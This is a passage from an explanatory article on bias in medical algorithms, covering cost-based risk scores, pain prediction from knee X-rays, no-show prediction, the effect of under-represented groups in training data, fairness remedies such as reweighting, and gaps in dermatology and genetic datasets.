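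Doctors at the original hospital seem to have done little to correct the ranking by picking out sicker patients. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected from a random draw among patients with similar scores, a difference small enough to be chance. If the programme had instead taken the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level of the score, the share would have been 26.9%.

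### X-ray grades and patients' pain

A proxy target can also be an expert's judgement. Doctors grade knee arthritis from X-rays using the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in White British populations. In the US, Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress or isolation, or the scale may overlook damage that is visible on the X-ray.

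A team that included two of the cost study's researchers tested these explanations in 2021. The team trained a neural network to predict the pain that patients reported, because a network trained to copy the doctors' grades would have missed anything the doctors missed. They trained it on 25,049 knee X-rays of 2,877 people and tested it on 11,320 of another 1,295 people.

Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average (the standard deviation was 16.2 points). Among patients with the same X-ray grade, the gap was 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for only 9% of the overall gap. Among patients with the same prediction from the network, the gap was 6.1 points, so the network accounted for 43%. The network also accounted for about twice as much of the gap between income groups as the grade did.

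The network predicted pain better than the grade did within racial groups, so it must have learned something about knees. It might also have recognised patients' race from their X-rays and predicted more pain for Black patients, which could account for part of the 43%. The team couldn't identify which features of the image the network relied on, and the network's predictions explained only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the grade.

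The choice of target could affect who gets a knee replacement. Under a simulated rule that required severe pain and a severe X-ray grade, 11% of Black patients' knees qualified for surgery. Replacing the grade with the network's prediction, while keeping the total number of severe knees the same, raised that share to 22%. The study did not test whether surgery would help these additional patients.

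### Missed appointments and double booking

A system can predict exactly what the clinic asked for and still cause harm when the prediction is used as a guide to something else. Clinics lose time when patients don't turn up, so some use software to predict who will miss an appointment and to book two patients into the same slot. If each patient has a 40% chance of missing the appointment, both will come 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), assuming their decisions are independent. If each has a 10% chance, both will come 81% of the time. The software therefore double-books the patients with the highest predicted risk, and those who do come are more likely to wait.

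Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, studied a large specialty clinic where Black patients missed more appointments than other patients. Under state-of-the-art scheduling methods, Black patients waited about 30% longer. These methods minimised a weighted sum of all patients' waiting time and the doctor's idle time and overtime, regardless of which patients waited. When Samorani and colleagues instead minimised the waiting time of whichever racial group would wait longest, the gap disappeared and the weighted sum stayed about the same. None of the methods they tried that ignored race achieved both.

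Another remedy is to use the prediction to help people attend. *AI tools built into EHRs present potential biases to vulnerable patient populations*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes how a team at the University of California, San Francisco, examined a tool from Epic, a major supplier of electronic health records, that predicts missed appointments. Its inputs included ethnicity, financial class and body mass index. The team rebuilt the tool without personal characteristics but realised that a history of missed appointments could still reflect an inflexible job or difficulty getting around. The team therefore dropped the idea of overbooking and allowed only uses that benefited the patient. Across 12 clinics, missed appointments fell by an average of 9% compared with the year before, although this comparison cannot show how much of the fall was due to the tool.

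More than 142 organisations now use Epic's model. Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues (2025), in *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show*, tested its first version on 92,457 patients at 12 community clinics in Texas, where 23% of appointments were missed. Given one patient who came and one who did not, the model ranked the absent patient as the higher risk only 58% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. It predicted 14% fewer missed appointments among Black patients than occurred. Because of this error, some Black patients would avoid a double booking at a clinic that overbooked, but some would miss out on a call at a clinic that phoned high-risk patients to offer help.

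The more accurate predictions are, the more it matters how they are used. *Behavioral and Engagement Predictors of Arthroplasty Clinic No-Shows* (Alananzeh, Khabaz and Liu, 2026) describes models for a joint replacement clinic. About 60% of missed appointments were among the fifth of visits the models rated riskiest. The paper recommends testing supportive outreach, with safeguards so that the predictions do not restrict anyone's access to care.

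### How to choose and check a target

Before a team looks at the available data, it can write down what it would most like to know when it makes the decision. For the extra-care programme, that might be how ill each patient will become or how much a nurse's calls would help. The team can then list the recorded quantities that come closest, train a model to predict each one from the same inputs, and use each model to fill the same number of places. A table like the one for the three retrained models would show who gains and loses a place under each target.

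Next, the team should compare patients from different subgroups who have the same score, using measures of health that are not part of the target. The invented network predicted emergency stays, so it could compare blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function between groups among patients with a predicted risk of about 20%. If those in group B were sicker, emergency stays might be the wrong target. But this model also underestimated group B's emergency stays, so the team would have to correct that error first and then check whether group B was still sicker at the same score.

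Researchers have also tried to compare targets before a system goes into use. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, published in September 2025, introduces AEquity, a measure based on how easily a model can learn from each subgroup's data. When total costs defined high risk, the measure differed between Black and White patients by 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52). There was no clear difference when active chronic conditions defined it (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.16). Among lower-risk patients, however, racial differences remained for every target. The measure can show that two subgroups differ, but a team still has to decide which target better represents need.

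The audit guide by Obermeyer and his co-authors advises teams to concentrate on the target, because a biased proxy makes an algorithm biased whatever inputs it uses. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) qualifies this advice for teams that have only a proxy. It shows that leaving out some inputs can make a score more accurate about need and more equitable.

In the earlier example, if the groups are the same size and the model's only input is each patient's number of conditions, it will predict $900 per condition for everyone, the average of $1,000 and $800. Patients in both groups will then qualify for a place with the same number of conditions. This makes the model's cost predictions less accurate but improves its ranking of patients by need. In practice, other inputs often reveal a patient's group. The commercial score left out race but used past spending,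 which was lower for Black patients at the same level of illness.

### The objection that need cannot be measured either

Predicting health instead of cost requires a way to measure health. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that there is "no single, precise way to measure it". A count of chronic conditions, for example, depends on diagnoses, and people who see doctors less often have fewer chances to be diagnosed.

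Underdiagnosis could even hide the bias from an audit. Suppose doctors diagnose every condition in group A but only four out of five in group B. If patients who cost $4,000 have four conditions in group A and five in group B, patients in both groups will have four on record. A comparison of recorded conditions at equal scores would find no difference.

*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that used age, race or ethnicity, and body mass index to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed a person with diabetes. Its scores underestimated the true risk in every group, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. A clinic that relied on the scores would screen too few people, especially in those groups. The paper concludes that this kind of problem rarely has a perfect solution.

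A team can still reject a bad measure without having a perfect one, by using several measures that are unlikely to fail in the same way. For example, a blood sugar reading does not depend on whether a doctor recognised the patient's diabetes, although somebody had to order the test. In the study of the commercial score, the condition counts and the physical measurements all indicated that Black patients were sicker at equal scores. Black patients also had fewer outpatient visits, so missed diagnoses would probably have made them look healthier than they were and the gap smaller than it was. That study covered one hospital, but *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (Singh and Ramamurthy, 2019) found that models trained on a nationally representative US survey inherited a similar bias, and that simple correction methods reduced it.

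If reasonable measures disagree, the team can calculate how much the disagreement matters. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) combines the predictions for *K* different targets into one score:

score(*x*) = α₁*ŷ*₁(*x*) + α₂*ŷ*₂(*x*) + … + α*ₖŷₖ*(*x*)

Here each *ŷ* is a prediction on a common scale, and the weights α are positive or zero and add up to 1. Suppose two patients are competing for the last place. The first scores 2.0 for chronic conditions and 0.5 for emergency visits, and the second scores 1.0 and 1.8. The first patient gets the place if the weight on chronic conditions is above about 57%; otherwise the second does.

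The method finds the share of people whose selection depends on the weights, and the largest and smallest number of places a subgroup could receive. If hardly anyone's selection changes, the argument over how to define need has little practical effect. If many people's selections change, choosing the weights means deciding whose needs come first, and the hospital's leaders should make that decision openly.

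### Cost-based scores since 2019

Obermeyer discussed how far the industry has come since his study in KFF's podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (June 2026). Predicting costs or hospital use is still common. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) reports that care programmes in Medicaid, the US public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, typically use risk scores for future costs, emergency visits or hospital stays to choose the 3% to 5% of members they help.

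Newer scores of this type can be less biased. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* (Patel, Baum and Basu, 2024) used data on 10 million Medicaid patients from 26 states and Washington, DC. A standard cost-based model found 3.4% of the at-risk patients, and its sensitivity was lower for Black patients than for White patients. The best new model found 11.3% without raising more false alarms, and its sensitivity was no longer lower for Black patients. It still missed most at-risk patients. It also still predicted the use and cost of care, so the improvement in sensitivity does not show that Black and White patients with equal scores were equally ill.

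Sheth and colleagues went further and tested ranking patients by how much the programme would help them. The predicted benefit is how much the programme is expected to reduce a patient's emergency visits and hospital stays. A comatose patient on a ventilator may have very high predicted costs but gain little from a phone call, while a patient who has just started insulin may cost less but avoid a crisis with a pharmacist's help.

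The study followed 9,266 Medicaid patients in Washington State in 2024. All the clinics first ranked patients by risk, then one group switched to ranking them by predicted benefit. Compared with the clinics that did not switch, emergency visits and hospital stays fell by 92.4 per 1,000 member-months (a member-month is one person enrolled for one month), with a 95% confidence interval of 72.0 to 113.0. The effect was similar across racial groups.

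The clinics' managers and the care company, Waymark, decided which clinics would switch, so other differences between the clinics may have influenced the result. Several authors work for Waymark, which is paid out of the savings from fewer visits. The new ranking also covered only the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk of a visit. Any sick patients whom that first score wrongly placed below the cutoff were never ranked by benefit. Because benefit meant fewer visits, relieving a patient's pain at home would not have counted unless it also prevented a visit.

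Expected spending also helps determine how much the US government pays private insurers for each older or disabled American they cover through Medicare Advantage. If a group has received too little care in the past, the payment formula can set the amounts for people in that group too low. The programme spends more than $450 billion a year, according to the Stanford HAI policy brief *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025), which proposes two fairer formulas.

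Hospitals that buy a risk score can ask what it predicts before they sign the contract. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) offers a checklist for auditing a product before purchase and sample contract clauses that require openness from vendors. Runquist thinks the leaders who choose these products have the most direct influence over whether AI widens disparities, at a time when the US government is narrowing its own requirements. He also notes that most of the evidence concerns bias against Black patients, and that much less is known about other groups.

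## Why too few patients from a group leads to errors

A system with a well-chosen target can still make more mistakes for a group that has few patients in the training data. Training minimises the average error across all patients, so a formula that cannot fit both a small group and a large one well will fit the large one better.

### One estimate for two groups

The simplest possible model, a single number, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a team wants to estimate the normal level of a substance in the blood. The true average is *a* in group A and *b* in group B, a difference of *d*, and group A supplies a share *w* of the records. The team picks one estimate *m* for everybody by minimising the average squared error. Leaving out the variation between individual patients, which stays the same whatever *m* is, that error is

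*w*(*m* − *a*)² + (1 − *w*)(*m* − *b*)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives *m* = *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*, the weighted average of the two true values. The estimate is therefore (1 − *w*)*d* away from group A's true value and *wd* away from group B's, so the squared error is (1 − *w*)²*d*² for A and *w*²*d*² for B.

If 90% of the records come from group A, the squared error is 0.01*d*² for A and 0.81*d*² for B, 81 times as large. With equal numbers from each group, the error is 0.25*d*² for both. With nobody from group B, the error for B is *d*², which is not much worse than with 10%. Raising a small group's share to half therefore reduces its error much more than removing its last few patients increases it.

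When *d* is zero, all these errors are zero, so under-representation does little harm if the groups do not differ in anything that matters for the prediction. A real neural network has millions of adjustable numbers and can learn a different pattern for each group if it is trained on enough examples. For such a model, *d* stands for the part of the difference that it has not learned.

### When to combine groups and when to collect more data

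With a limited number of patients, chance adds to the error. If the variance between patients is σ², an average over *n* patients has a variance of σ²/*n*. With *n* patients from group A and *k* from group B, the expected squared error for group B is

- *w*²*d*² + σ²/(*n* + *k*) if the team pools both groups, where *w* = *n*/(*n* + *k*)
- σ²/*k* if it uses only group B's patients

The table shows the results for *d* = 1 and σ² = 100.

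| Patients from A | Patients from B | Error for B, pooled | Error for B, separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 1,800 | 100 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 900 | 200 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

With 100 patients from group B, pooling them with group A gives a slightly better estimate for B than using B's patients alone, because the larger sample reduces chance error by more than the error added by the difference between the groups. With 200, the separate estimate is clearly better. Doubling the number of patients from group A instead makes the pooled estimate slightly worse for B, because it moves the estimate closer to A's true value.

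Pooling is better for group B when *d*² is less than σ²(1/*n* + 1/*k*). Here, pooling is better until the team has about 113 patients from group B. If *d* were zero, pooling would always be better, and 1,000 patients from group A alone would serve group B as well as a mixed sample of 1,000.

### Experiments that change the mix of patients

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known test of this effect in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. They trained neural networks to recognise 14 conditions in chest X-rays, varying the share of images from women from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points while keeping the total at 48,568 images. They repeated the experiment 20 times. Men's and women's images included the same number of cases of each condition, because a network might otherwise use sex as a shortcut to the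 diagnosis. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* studied that problem by making disease more common in images from men.

Larrazabal and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a system scores a random patient with a condition higher than a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Networks trained on one sex did worse on the other. Even when the smaller group supplied 25% of the images, its average AUC was significantly lower than with an equal split. But networks trained on an equal split did about as well on each sex as networks trained on that sex alone because, unlike the single blood estimate, they could fit both groups.

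However, imbalance does not explain every performance gap between the sexes. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) examined the same two public X-ray collections as the 2020 study in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*. The models' performance on men relative to women differed strongly between the collections, which suggests that the gaps come mainly from how each collection was created rather than from anatomy.

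Studies that only observe existing datasets cannot separate these causes. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that a model did best on patients aged 40 to 64 in three collections and worse on younger and older patients, who were under-represented. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found unequal performance by race in a collection with 7.1% Black patients. Either gap could have come from having too few patients, but older patients' X-rays may also be harder to interpret.

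In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested many kinds of subgroup in the same way. They took pretrained models and trained them further on 11 mixes of each pair of subgroups, varying one subgroup's share from 0% to 100% while keeping the total amount of data the same. For a model that detects fluid around the lungs, the share of older patients made no difference to its accuracy on them. A skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the further training included none of them.

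Their explanation resembles the role of *d* in the blood example. Before its final step, a neural network turns each image into a list of numbers. If these lists look alike for two groups of patients with the same diagnosis, the network can apply what it learns from one group to the other. Alloula and colleagues measured the difference with total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Suppose this distance is at most ε, and two models share the same lists but learned their final step from different mixes of patients. Then, for any subgroup,

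|difference in subgroup accuracy| ≤ 2ε + |difference in overall accuracy|

If ε is 0.02 and the models' overall accuracy differs by 1 percentage point, their accuracy on a subgroup can differ by at most 5 points. In the experiments, this distance predicted which subgroups would benefit from a larger share of the data. Neither a subgroup's small share of the earlier training data nor its poor initial performance predicted this.

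Alloula and colleagues found that balancing the data by sex or race had little effect on two large X-ray models, while balancing by the angle of the X-ray or the type of procedure raised average subgroup accuracy by 2 to 3 points. The apparent conflict with the 2020 result on sex may come from a difference in training. Alloula and colleagues mostly adjusted only the last layer of models that had probably already been trained on X-rays of many men and women, whereas the 2020 study trained whole networks. When Alloula and colleagues trained whole networks on their own datasets, the effects were up to ten times as large. They also compared White patients with everyone else combined, which could hide a problem in one smaller group.

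The best mix of patients in the training data can also depend on how many examples a team can afford to label. Jimenez-del-Toro, Ozbulak and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets*, trained a chest X-ray model to detect an enlarged heart using patients under 60, patients aged 60 or over, or both. They scored it by average precision, which summarises positive predictive value across thresholds. With 100 positive training examples, the mixed model scored 0.54 on a test set of all ages, the model trained on younger patients 0.60 and the one trained on older patients 0.64. With 500, neither single-group model was significantly better than the mixed one.

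This does not contradict the advice to pool small samples, because the mixed set was no larger than the others. The experiment shows which images to label when the number of images is fixed, not whether to add one group's images to another's. Most people in the data with an enlarged heart were older, which may be why training on older patients did well at first. The margins of error also exclude how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

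### Missing patients compared with wrong labels

Under-representation may matter less than other faults in the data. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) altered training data by either removing patients from the disadvantaged group or changing some of that group's positive labels to negative, as if doctors had missed the disease. They then tested the resulting models on unaltered data. The table shows the gap in sensitivity, in percentage points, for their two medical datasets.

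| Change to the training data | Men minus women, chest X-rays | Lighter minus darkest skin, skin images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9 |
| 80% of the group removed | 3 | 11 |
| Whole group removed | 6 | 11 |
| 20% of positive labels flipped | 9 | 16 |
| 80% of positive labels flipped | 40 | 21 |

Flipping a fifth of the labels widened the gap more than removing every patient in the group. Removing the whole group significantly widened the gap in only one of six further comparisons, which used non-medical data such as records of income and reoffending.

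Wrong labels had the largest effect in datasets with strong proxy inputs, which reveal a characteristic without naming it. For example, a classifier could tell men's X-rays from women's almost perfectly (AUC 0.998). A model that can recognise women can learn from wrong labels to classify diseased women as healthy without changing its predictions for men. If the inputs reveal little about the group, the wrong labels tend to lower sensitivity for everyone, and the gap between groups grows less.

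The contrast is partly due to each group's original share of the data. People with the darkest skin appeared in only 14% of the skin images before Ceccon and colleagues removed anyone. In the blood example, reducing group B's share from 10% to zero raises its squared error only from 0.81*d*² to *d*². The experiment therefore shows that losing an already small group changes little, but not what would happen if that group's share rose to half. Women made up nearly half of the X-ray data, and removing them had a clear effect. The researchers also chose how many labels to flip, so the table does not show how common such errors are in real records.

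When a fifth of the labels were flipped, six of the eight comparisons showed a smaller gap with the group left out of training than with it included. But in five of those six, the improvement was smaller than its standard deviation. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results to justify neglecting inclusion. They suggest saving scarce, well-labelled data from disadvantaged groups for testing, where it can reveal a failure even if training on it would do little to prevent one.

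### Choosing which patients to add

AEquity, the measure used earlier to compare costs and chronic conditions as targets, can also help a team decide whose data to collect. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) train a network to compress and reconstruct images. They then track how quickly its errors fall as they add examples from group A, from group B and from both together. If the combined data are no harder to learn than each group's data, they recommend collecting equal numbers from each group. If the combined data are harder to learn, they recommend concentrating on the group that needs more examples.

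The team applied this to 1,024 chest X-rays, half from Black patients and half from White patients, and used the result to choose about 30,000 images for training. The gap in AUC between the two groups shrank by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the condition. These percentages can make the improvement look larger than it was. The 96.5% was for an enlarged heart, where the gap fell from 1.9 points to 0.1. The gain was more useful for partly collapsed lungs, where AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.69 for Black patients and from 0.69 to 0.70 for White patients. For lung consolidation, a sign of pneumonia, the gap narrowed but AUC fell by about 0.04 in both groups.

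With a stronger model type, the method recommended the original mix for four of the nine findings, so nothing changed for those four. For pneumonia, AUC rose from 0.771 to 0.784 for Black patients with no loss for White patients, but most other changes were small, and performance on two findings got slightly worse for both groups. AEquity seems useful for deciding where to spend a collection budget, but the X-ray results show that the gains are not always large. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that collecting data is expensive and that a history of mistreatment may make some communities reluctant to take part.

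A team that cannot recruit more patients can generate artificial images. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) used a generator that allowed detailed control over the X-rays. The real training set had 25,141 examples from White men but only 1,221 from Asian women. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) compared a newer generator with an earlier one across 48 ways of training a classifier. On two X-ray collections, the median AUC was higher with the newer generator in all ten sex, race and age groups.

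That comparison was between two generators, so it does not show that artificial images can replace an equal number of real ones. A generator also has to learn what a small group's disease looks like from the same few patients. If those patients' images do not include an unusual form of the disease, the generator cannot reliably produce it.

### Changing the training

Another option is to keep the data and make the smaller group count for more. Reweighting does this by replacing the overall average error with, for example,

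½ × (average error in group A) + ½ × (average error in group B)

In the blood example with 900 and 100 patients, giving both groups equal total weight lowers the expected squared error for group B from 0.91 under pooling to 0.53, which is also lower than the error of a separate estimate. Group A's error rises from 0.11 to 0.53. Resampling has a similar effect by using the smaller group's records more often in training. Training for the worst-off group goes further by minimising whichever group's error is largest at the time.

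Zhang, Dunn and colleagues (2025) compared these remedies with their new method, CMAC-MMD, in *Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Disease Classification*. The models classified skin lesions as benign or malignant, using a collection of 10,015 images. The table gives the largest difference in sensitivity between any two of six subgroups defined by age and sex.

| Training method | AUC | Largest sensitivity gap |
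|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.94 | 50 points |
| Resampling | 0.96 | 31 points |
| Reweighting | 0.97 | 28 points |
| Worst-off group | 0.92 | 46 points |
| CMAC-MMD | 0.97 | 26 points |

Reweighting improved both numbers, while training for the worst-off group lowered AUC and barely reduced the gap. Women aged 40 or under had the lowest AUC under standard training, and training for the worst-off group lowered it from 0.84 to 0.83. The training data probably contained only about 40 cancers from these women, and giving so few images more weight can make a model memorise them instead of learning a general pattern. Extra weight also cannot fix blurred images or wrong labels.

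These remedies require developers to know which group each training patient belongs to. Djiberou Mahamadou and Trotsyuk (2024), in *Revisiting Technical Bias Mitigation Strategies*, report that records often lack this information and that most health insurers do not collect it. In mental health research they describe, reweighting was best suited to predicting violence, while adding artificial data was best suited to recognising depression. So a team will usually have to test several remedies on its own task.

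### Equality by making one group worse off

A correction can close a gap between groups without helping anyone. In the blood example, the team could equalise the two groups' errors by raising group A's error from 0.11 to 0.91. Critics call this levelling down. It is hard to defend in diagnosis, because a Black patient gains nothing when a system misses more disease in White patients. A programme with limited places is different, because a place that one patient loses can go to someone who needs it more.

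In the example, reweighting lowers group B's error by 0.38 but raises group A's by 0.42, so it is a trade-off rather than pure levelling down. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm an error does in each group and how many patients each group has. A team can only judge this if it reports each group's results before and after the correction. The X-ray result for lung consolidation would look like a success to someone who saw only the size of the gap between the groups, although both groups ended up worse off.

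Some corrections fail even to narrow the gap. Zhang and colleagues tested an existing fairness method, FairCLIP, on detecting the eye disease glaucoma. AUC fell from 0.71 to 0.67, and the largest sensitivity gap grew from 41 points to 43. With a version that corrected for age, sex and race together, the gap grew to 66 points.

### A method reported to avoid the trade-off

CMAC-MMD appeared in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026, and Yesil Science's *New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* (2026) presented it as evidence that a fairer system need not be less accurate. The method works on models that compare an image with written descriptions of possible diagnoses. For each training image, it calculates how much better the correct description fits than the best wrong one. It then adds a penalty when the distribution of these margins differs between subgroups:

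total loss = ordinary loss + 0.5 × difference between subgroups' margins

The training aims to make the model assign the correct answer equal confidence in every subgroup. It requires patients' age, sex or race, but a clinic can use the trained model without them.

The results on the skin images support the claim that no group has to do worse for another to do better. Missed cancers fell from 64 to 46 out of 379, with decreases in all six subgroups. But plain reweighting achieved the same AUC and almost the same gap, so most of the improvement did not require the new method.

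The size of the reduction is also uncertain. The test set contained only 13 cancers in women aged 40 or under and 8 in men of that age. Based on the published counts of missed cancers, the sensitivity gap shrank from 28 points to 20. If the new model had found one more cancer among the younger men, the gap would have been 10 points. The paper's headline figures instead show the gap shrinking from 50 points to 26. They may be averages over several training runs, but the paper does not explain the difference.

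The evidence for glaucoma is weaker. AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.72, which could be chance, and the model still missed 521 of 721 cases, compared with 549 before. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest sensitivity gap fell from 41 points to 31, but by their own counts it grew slightly, from 30 points to 32. This is because older men who were not White gained more than younger White women, whose cases the model almost always missed.

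Zhang and colleagues also tested the skin model on about 12,000 images from another collection. Its sensitivity gap was 15 points, compared with 23 for the model with standard training, and their AUCs were similar (0.76 and 0.77). The fairness benefit carried over to new images, but both models were far less accurate than on the original collection, where their AUCs were 0.97 and 0.94. These tests all used stored images, so they do not show whether doctors using the system would diagnose more patients correctly.

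## Which patients are missing from medical datasets

To correct under-representation, a team first has to find out which groups have too little data. When a dataset does not record race, skin tone or income, researchers have to estimate who is missing. They have done this most thoroughly for skin images and genetic studies, where they have also measured how much accuracy drops for the missing groups.

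### Skin images

*A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2026) combined 29 public datasets into a collection of 1,135,082 images. Skin types V and VI, the two darkest on the Fitzpatrick scale, made up 5.8% of the images but, by the researchers' estimate, 43.8% of dermatology visits worldwide. Children made up 3.0% of the images but 31.2% of the comparison population.

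Fewer than 3% of the images came with a recorded skin type, so Gröger and colleagues trained a model to estimate the rest. If that model mistook even 3% of the lighter images for dark skin, the true share of dark skin would be about half the reported figure. The true share could be near 43.8% only if the model made a very large error in the other direction. The scale is also a weak measure. It describes how skin reacts to sunlight, and Alluhaibi notes that it was never meant as a general scale of skin tone.

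Duplicate images can make a small group look larger than it is. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) reports the effect of removing near-identical pictures from Fitzpatrick17k, a widely used collection of skin images. In the part that dermatologists had annotated in detail, the number of light-skin images fell by 23%, from 1,524 to 1,176, and the number of dark-skin images fell by 43%, from 424 to 242.

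Much of the imbalance comes from where the images were taken and why. Most are from North America, Western Europe and Australia, and the biggest archives focus on skin cancer, which is more common in people with light skin. Cancer archives also have less reason to include children, and stricter rules on consent and privacy make children's images harder to share. But Gröger and colleagues found few images even of common childhood conditions such as eczema. They also found that newer datasets keep widening the range of diseases shown on light skin but have hardly widened it for dark skin.

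### The Diverse Dermatology Images test

Until 2022, no public test set contained biopsy-confirmed cancers on dark skin. *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) introduced one, built from ten years of records at Stanford's clinics. The Diverse Dermatology Images set has 656 photographs of biopsied lesions: 208 on light skin (types I and II, 49 cancers), 241 on types III and IV (74 cancers) and 207 on dark skin (types V and VI, 48 cancers). The researchers matched the light-skin and dark-skin patients as closely as they could by diagnosis, age, sex and date of the photograph, so that a difference in performance would not simply reflect different diseases.

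They tested three models that distinguish cancers from harmless lesions, then retrained two of them on some of the new images. The table shows AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Original test | Light skin | Dark skin | Light skin, retrained | Dark skin, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 | – | – |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
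| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

With thresholds chosen using older data, ModelDerm found 41% of the cancers on light skin and 12% of those on dark skin. DeepDerm found 69% and 23%, respectively. HAM 10000 missed nearly all the cancers in both groups, so its threshold was useless on these photographs.

For all three models, accuracy fell more from the original tests to the new light-skin images than from light skin to dark skin. The new set was harder because it included rare diseases, and every lesion had looked suspicious enough for a doctor to biopsy. HAM 10000 was also trained only on magnified images, whereas these were ordinary clinical photographs. An earlier analysis, *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou, Voldrahalli and colleagues, 2021), found that on common diseases alone, ModelDerm, whose training data included Asian as well as White patients, did about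 as well on dark skin (0.70) as on light skin (0.68). The other two models still did worse on dark skin.

In the 2021 analysis, researchers also tried training DeepDerm to improve its results for the worst-off group, which left AUC at 0.62 on light skin and 0.50 on dark skin. They had no skin-tone labels for the training images, so they had to balance the model across image sources instead. Retraining on diverse images worked much better, but the retraining and test images came from the same clinics, so the gain might be smaller on photographs from elsewhere.

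### Skin tone or unfamiliar diseases?

Later systems are more accurate, but they still perform worse on darker skin. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (Tjiu and Lu, 2025) combined results from six studies that reported performance by skin tone. AUC was 0.89 for lighter skin (types I to III) and 0.82 for darker skin (types IV to VI).

Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, argue that unfamiliar diseases are a bigger problem than skin tone. They measured the balanced accuracy (the average share of correct answers across categories) of a model trained on skin cancer images. It scored 0.62 on the kinds of lesion in its training, but only 0.21 on a collection made up mostly of rashes, infections and other conditions missing from it. That collection had seven categories, so guessing would score 0.14. On the Stanford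 images, the gap between skin-tone groups was 0.14, and the model did worst on the lightest skin.

That comparison cannot settle how large the effect of skin tone is. The two tests involved different tasks, and the skin-tone gap was the difference between the best and worst of three groups, each with only 55 to 77 test images. Such a gap is almost always above zero, even if the groups differ only by chance. The experiment does show that adding more images of cancers on dark skin would not prepare a model for eczema on dark skin. Kunwor and colleagues had more success with a model already trained on a wide range of skin conditions, which reached 0.41 with ten labelled examples per category.

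### Genetic studies

Genome-wide association studies compare the DNA of many people to find variants that are more common in those with a disease. By mid-2025, 90.53% of participants in these studies were of European ancestry, according to Pomales-Matos, Lyerly and colleagues (2026), in *Ancestry gaps in cardiovascular GWAS*. The GWAS Diversity Monitor, a website described by the University of Oxford, put the share at 89.31% in March 2020. Da Silva, Birminghamm and colleagues (2026), in *Bias-Mitigated AI as a Foundation for Resilient and Effective Health Systems*, give an estimate of 80%, although people of European ancestry make up 16% of the world's population.

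The 90.53% figure includes the same people again each time another study uses their DNA. If 100 studies each use the same 500,000 volunteers, they add 50 million participants to the total. The figure partly measures how often researchers reuse the same European collections. UK Biobank is popular because researchers can easily use its data and no African collection of similar size exists. Large Asian collections exist, but Gupta (2025) reports that 93% of their data is used only locally.

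Counting studies instead of participants shows some progress. The share of studies with more than 10% non-European participants rose from 23.2% before 2017 to 35.1% by the end of 2024, according to *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications*.

### Why genetic risk scores lose accuracy

Researchers use the results of these studies to build polygenic risk scores, which estimate a person's inherited risk of a disease:

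score = β₁*g*₁ + β₂*g*₂ + … + βₘ*g*ₘ

Each *g* is the number of copies of a variant that a person carries (0, 1 or 2), and each β is a weight estimated from the study's participants. Many of these variants are markers that do not cause disease themselves but tend to be inherited together with a nearby variant that does. How reliably the two are inherited together differs between populations.

Suppose a marker has a correlation of 0.9 with the harmful variant in one population and 0.5 in another. If the harmful variant has the same effect in both, the marker captures 81% of its contribution to differences in risk in the first population (0.9²) but only 25% in the second (0.5²). A score based on a European study also omits harmful variants too rare among Europeans for the study to detect.

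Pomales-Matos and colleagues review the effect on heart disease. In a 2024 study by Topriceanu and colleagues, scores for cardiovascular disease had an AUC of 0.77 for White Europeans, 0.74 for South Asians and 0.66 for people of African ancestry. Another team found that predictions for the tenth of African Americans genetically furthest from the centre of the training population were about a quarter as accurate as those for people closest to it.

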